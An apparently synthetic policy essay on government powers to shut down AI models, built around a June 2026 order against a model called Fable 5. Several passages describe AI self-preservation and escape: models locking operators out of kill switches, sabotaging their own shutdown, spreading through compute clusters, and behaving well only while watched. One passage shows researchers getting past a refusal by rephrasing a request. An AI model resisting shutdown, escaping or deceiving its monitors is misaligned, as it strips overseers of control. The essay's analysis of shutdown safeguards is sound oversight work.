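Cutting off a region's electricity to stop a model would hurt people, but even an order to one cooperative company can do damage. The June 2026 order kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 days, and critics of shutdown powers draw most of their evidence from it. Some of their objections apply to any shutdown, while others apply mainly to a hasty one ordered under a law written for another purpose.

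### Services that depend on a model

British lawmakers pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew it. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work between suppliers or hesitate to use the best American models in critical operations. She calls this a tax on productivity. According to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order, told the court that losing access was making its business less viable.

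The order also took a tool away from people who defend computer networks. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris described how Amazon's researchers asked Fable to review code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argued that because these were ordinary defensive requests, Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic's later classifier blocks additional harmless requests, which partly supports her argument.

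Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter against the controls. But the letter also said that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. If that is right, defenders could have done much of the same work with other models, and the main harm to them was having to switch. None of these critics cites an attack that succeeded because defenders had lost access.

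Badly worded restrictions can do more harm if they last. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among dozens of countries, added rules on "intrusion software". Moussouris, who helped renegotiate them for the United States, says the wording was so broad that it also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. It took negotiators years to win exemptions for defensive work.

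Lieu accepts that the June order was too blunt, but he compares a proper shutdown power to the recall of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison is a fair argument for having the power, but it understates the disruption, because owners can often keep driving a recalled car until it is repaired, while a shutdown cuts off every customer of a hosted model at once.

### The switch as a target

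In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists imagines a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control, is attacking the electricity grid and has changed the passwords on its own servers. They argue that a kill switch would not solve this problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They want regulation to focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

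A switch that runs on the same servers as the model may fail when it is needed, because a model that has locked out its operators may have locked them out of the switch as well. That is a reason to put a second cut-off somewhere the model can't reach, for instance with the compute provider. A switch would still be needed alongside testing and resilience.

The claim about new dangers is weaker, because the developer of a hosted model already controls the servers. Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours, although no American statute had required it to build a switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that AI companies were already building their own emergency brakes. An attacker who stole the right administrator's password could therefore shut down a model today. The AI Kill Switch Act also would not give officials their own switch.

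A system that can stop every copy of a model is valuable if the model resists being shut down, but it also increases the danger, because a single stolen password or software error could cut off every customer. An attacker could also forge a shutdown order, so a company should confirm any order through a channel agreed in advance. It could let one employee pause a model briefly but require two to approve a longer shutdown.

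With licensed chips, one regulator's key could affect many companies. Slashdot reported in 2024 that researchers who proposed such a system had warned that criminals might exploit it. A developer could usually reverse a malicious shutdown of a hosted model, so an outage at one company would be catastrophic only if vital services depended on its model and had no substitute.

### Politics and thin evidence

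According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed his researchers' findings about Fable to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Anthropic said in a statement on the day of the order that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Rasser argues that the process was already open to capture by industry, because the outcome depended on which chief executive could phone which cabinet secretary.

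Critics also suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic since February, and Rozenshtein recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Pentagon's earlier break with the company in response to the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether security was the real reason. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that officials had singled out "a disfavored firm" when the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that later administrations could use the precedent against any company they found inconvenient.

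The evidence of retaliation is circumstantial. Within two weeks, officials had also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which suggests they really were worried about hacking. But Rasser's argument doesn't depend on their motives, because even officials with good evidence should have to put it in writing and let someone independent check it.

Public fear could also encourage overuse, because after a frightening incident an official might gain more politically from a dramatic shutdown than from a narrow repair. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. The article warns that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be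 justified.

Officials could still abuse their power without a new law, because they have already shown that they will improvise. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that without legislation the government can regulate AI companies only by contorting export controls and supply-chain designations. An opinion piece in Transformer, an AI news publication, called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

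Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes limiting a new power to the four risks covered by its proposed tests, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and protecting against political favouritism. The limit would, for example, stop an official from halting a model because of its political answers. It would not have prevented the June order, which was about cybersecurity, so a law also needs a rule about evidence.

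### Users who move out of reach

The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model any business could download and run. Japan's Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents these launches as responses to Washington. But Z.ai must have trained its model before the order, so the order could only have affected the timing and the sales pitch.

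Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that in late 2024, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, and that in 2026 they accounted for about 61 percent of use among its top models. This rise began long before June, and low prices probably explain much of it. The figures show that users have alternatives, but not that the order caused them to switch.

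Foreign governments have a stronger reason to look for alternatives. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, argued that the United States had shown it could cut off its allies unilaterally and "without meaningful recourse". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replied that nobody should interpret the order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. Americans lost access too, which supports his view. But a hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable would have the same reason to find a substitute whatever the US government had intended.

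Other countries also doubt how much their own shutdown switches could achieve. The British government rejected calls for one in September. Hale (2026) reported the decision under the headline *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, which quotes the argument that superintelligences built in the United States would overrun Britain anyway.

Maldonado proposes that before restricting a hosted American model, the government should show that open-weight or foreign systems do not already offer the dangerous capability. If they do, the restriction adds no security and pushes users towards models that no American authority can patch or monitor. In a July post, Moussouris wrote that the loss of Fable and Mythos had inconvenienced Chinese developers, who use American models to train their own, but had not slowed them down.

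The test is sensible for misuse, since a hacker who loses one model can switch to another that is just as good. But it makes no sense for loss of control, because if a model is sabotaging its own shutdown, officials need to stop that model whether or not a Chinese model has the same skills.

### Graduated remedies and a standard of evidence

Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Maldonado proposes a procedure based on similar principles, with written notice, an opportunity to respond and repair, fixed deadlines and an appeal. She models it on how security researchers report software flaws. The government would confidentially tell the company about a jailbreak, the company would have a set time to fix it, and regulators would take further action only if the repair failed.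 She also wants a standard scale for rating jailbreaks, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to everyone.

Rasser proposes a series of remedies that depend on the seriousness of the problem.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditional release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
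| An acute national-security threat | An emergency order, a classified review and referral to other agencies |

In June, these options would have been useful only if the government and Anthropic had agreed on the jailbreak's severity. Rasser therefore wants Congress to create an independent agency that can test claims about how dangerous a jailbreak is, and to let a restriction continue only if the agency has validated the danger and explained its finding in writing. To keep the agency independent, he recommends fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, public findings, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees.

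The agency would need far more money than CAISI, the Commerce Department testing body it would likely be built from, now receives. CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost about $84 million a year.

A law must also specify how much danger justifies intervention. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) criticised draft legislation circulated by Anthropic because it would allow dozens of projected deaths before the government could step in. The word "free" is misleading, since a threshold based on projected deaths lets officials act before anyone has died. But a death count measures only the severity of an outcome, not its likelihood. A 1 percent chance of 5,000 deaths has the same expected toll as 50 certain deaths, and a statute should specify whether both would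 qualify.

### Stopping first and proving later

All these protections take time. A week's notice lets a company patch a jailbreak, but it also gives an escaped model a week to spread. Strict standards of proof also delay action, because a model that hides its behaviour leaves less evidence.

A simplified example shows when officials should act before they have proof. Suppose a halt costs customers $10 million a day, a review takes three days, and one alarm in ten is real. Halting the model during the review costs $30 million. If a real alarm means the model is spreading and will do an extra $1 billion of damage in those three days, waiting costs 0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million on average, so officials should halt the model first. If a real alarm means a jailbreak that will do an extra $50 million of damage, waiting costs only 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million on average, so they should review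 first.

The length of the review matters as much as the size of the danger. At the same daily cost, a halt as long as June's would total $180 million. Stopping a model on weak evidence is much easier to justify if somebody will check that evidence within days.

Rasser's emergency procedure begins with a 72-hour review. The agency could then issue a temporary order, and would have to publish a full written decision within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. He argues that 72 hours is enough because reviewers would only check one specific claim against results they already had from pre-release testing. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five major developers.

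In June, this procedure would have left Fable online over the weekend while reviewers examined Amazon's report. On the public evidence, that would probably have done little harm. But in July, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours, so a 72-hour review would have ended far too late.

When a model may be spreading, it should be halted first and kept off during the 72-hour review. The two main bills in Congress would let officials act first, but they allow a mistaken order to last too long. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date, and the FRONTIER Act allows a provisional order to last 45 days with almost no court review. A better rule would end the halt after three days unless an independent reviewer confirmed the danger, and would require new evidence before officials could issue another order. Similarly, federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining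 order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days.

Automatic expiry has a serious weakness when a model may be deceptive. Reviewers who find nothing in three days have not shown that the model is safe, and returning it to full service could give it another chance to escape. But officials could make the same argument about any model, because a deceptive model would also behave well. If the law accepted suspicion alone, officials could keep any model offline indefinitely.

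Under one compromise, the developer would have to show that a model was safe to restart if records showed that it had interfered with a shutdown or concealed its actions. If officials had only a suspicion, the shutdown order would lapse, but the developer would temporarily limit the model's permissions while testing continued. Like any rule that requires evidence, this one would fail if the model had hidden all the evidence.

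### Notice and fallback systems

Customers had no warning in June. When the danger is misuse, officials could often give hospitals and other essential services a few hours to switch to an alternative. But if the model might resist being shut down, an announcement could alert it too, especially if it can read its users' email. Essential services should therefore register with the developer beforehand and prepare to lose the model without notice.

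A fallback can be as simple as an older model. The June order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so customers could still use those. But a second supplier is safer, because a company might shut down several models at once, as OpenAI did with a whole family of related models after the July breach. Maldonado is right to count this duplication as a cost, though it also protects customers against ordinary outages.

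Good fallbacks reduce the harm of a mistaken order, which makes it easier to justify acting early. If they cut the cost in the example from $10 million to $1 million a day, a three-day halt costs $3 million, less than the $5 million expected cost of waiting. Officials should then stop the model first even for the jailbreak. But they may also use a cheaper shutdown more carelessly, so the expiry date and the independent review would still be necessary.

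### Conditions for restart

Maldonado notes that the June settlement produced no published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune. DW reported that his letter lifting the controls mentioned an agreement to proactively detect and address security risks. An engineer could not test for either of these, which leaves room for the government to make unrelated demands.

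If a jailbreak prompted the shutdown, the order should specify the technique and how reliably the new safeguards must block it, and an independent tester should check the result. The model could return in stages, as Mythos 5 did. If the company meets the conditions, the order should end without further negotiation.

Passing a test is weaker evidence when the model itself caused the danger, because it might behave well only while people are watching. The conditions should then include requirements that don't depend on the model's behaviour. The developer could be required to account for every copy of the model, replace any passwords the model might have seen, and show that it can cut off the servers without using any system the model can change.
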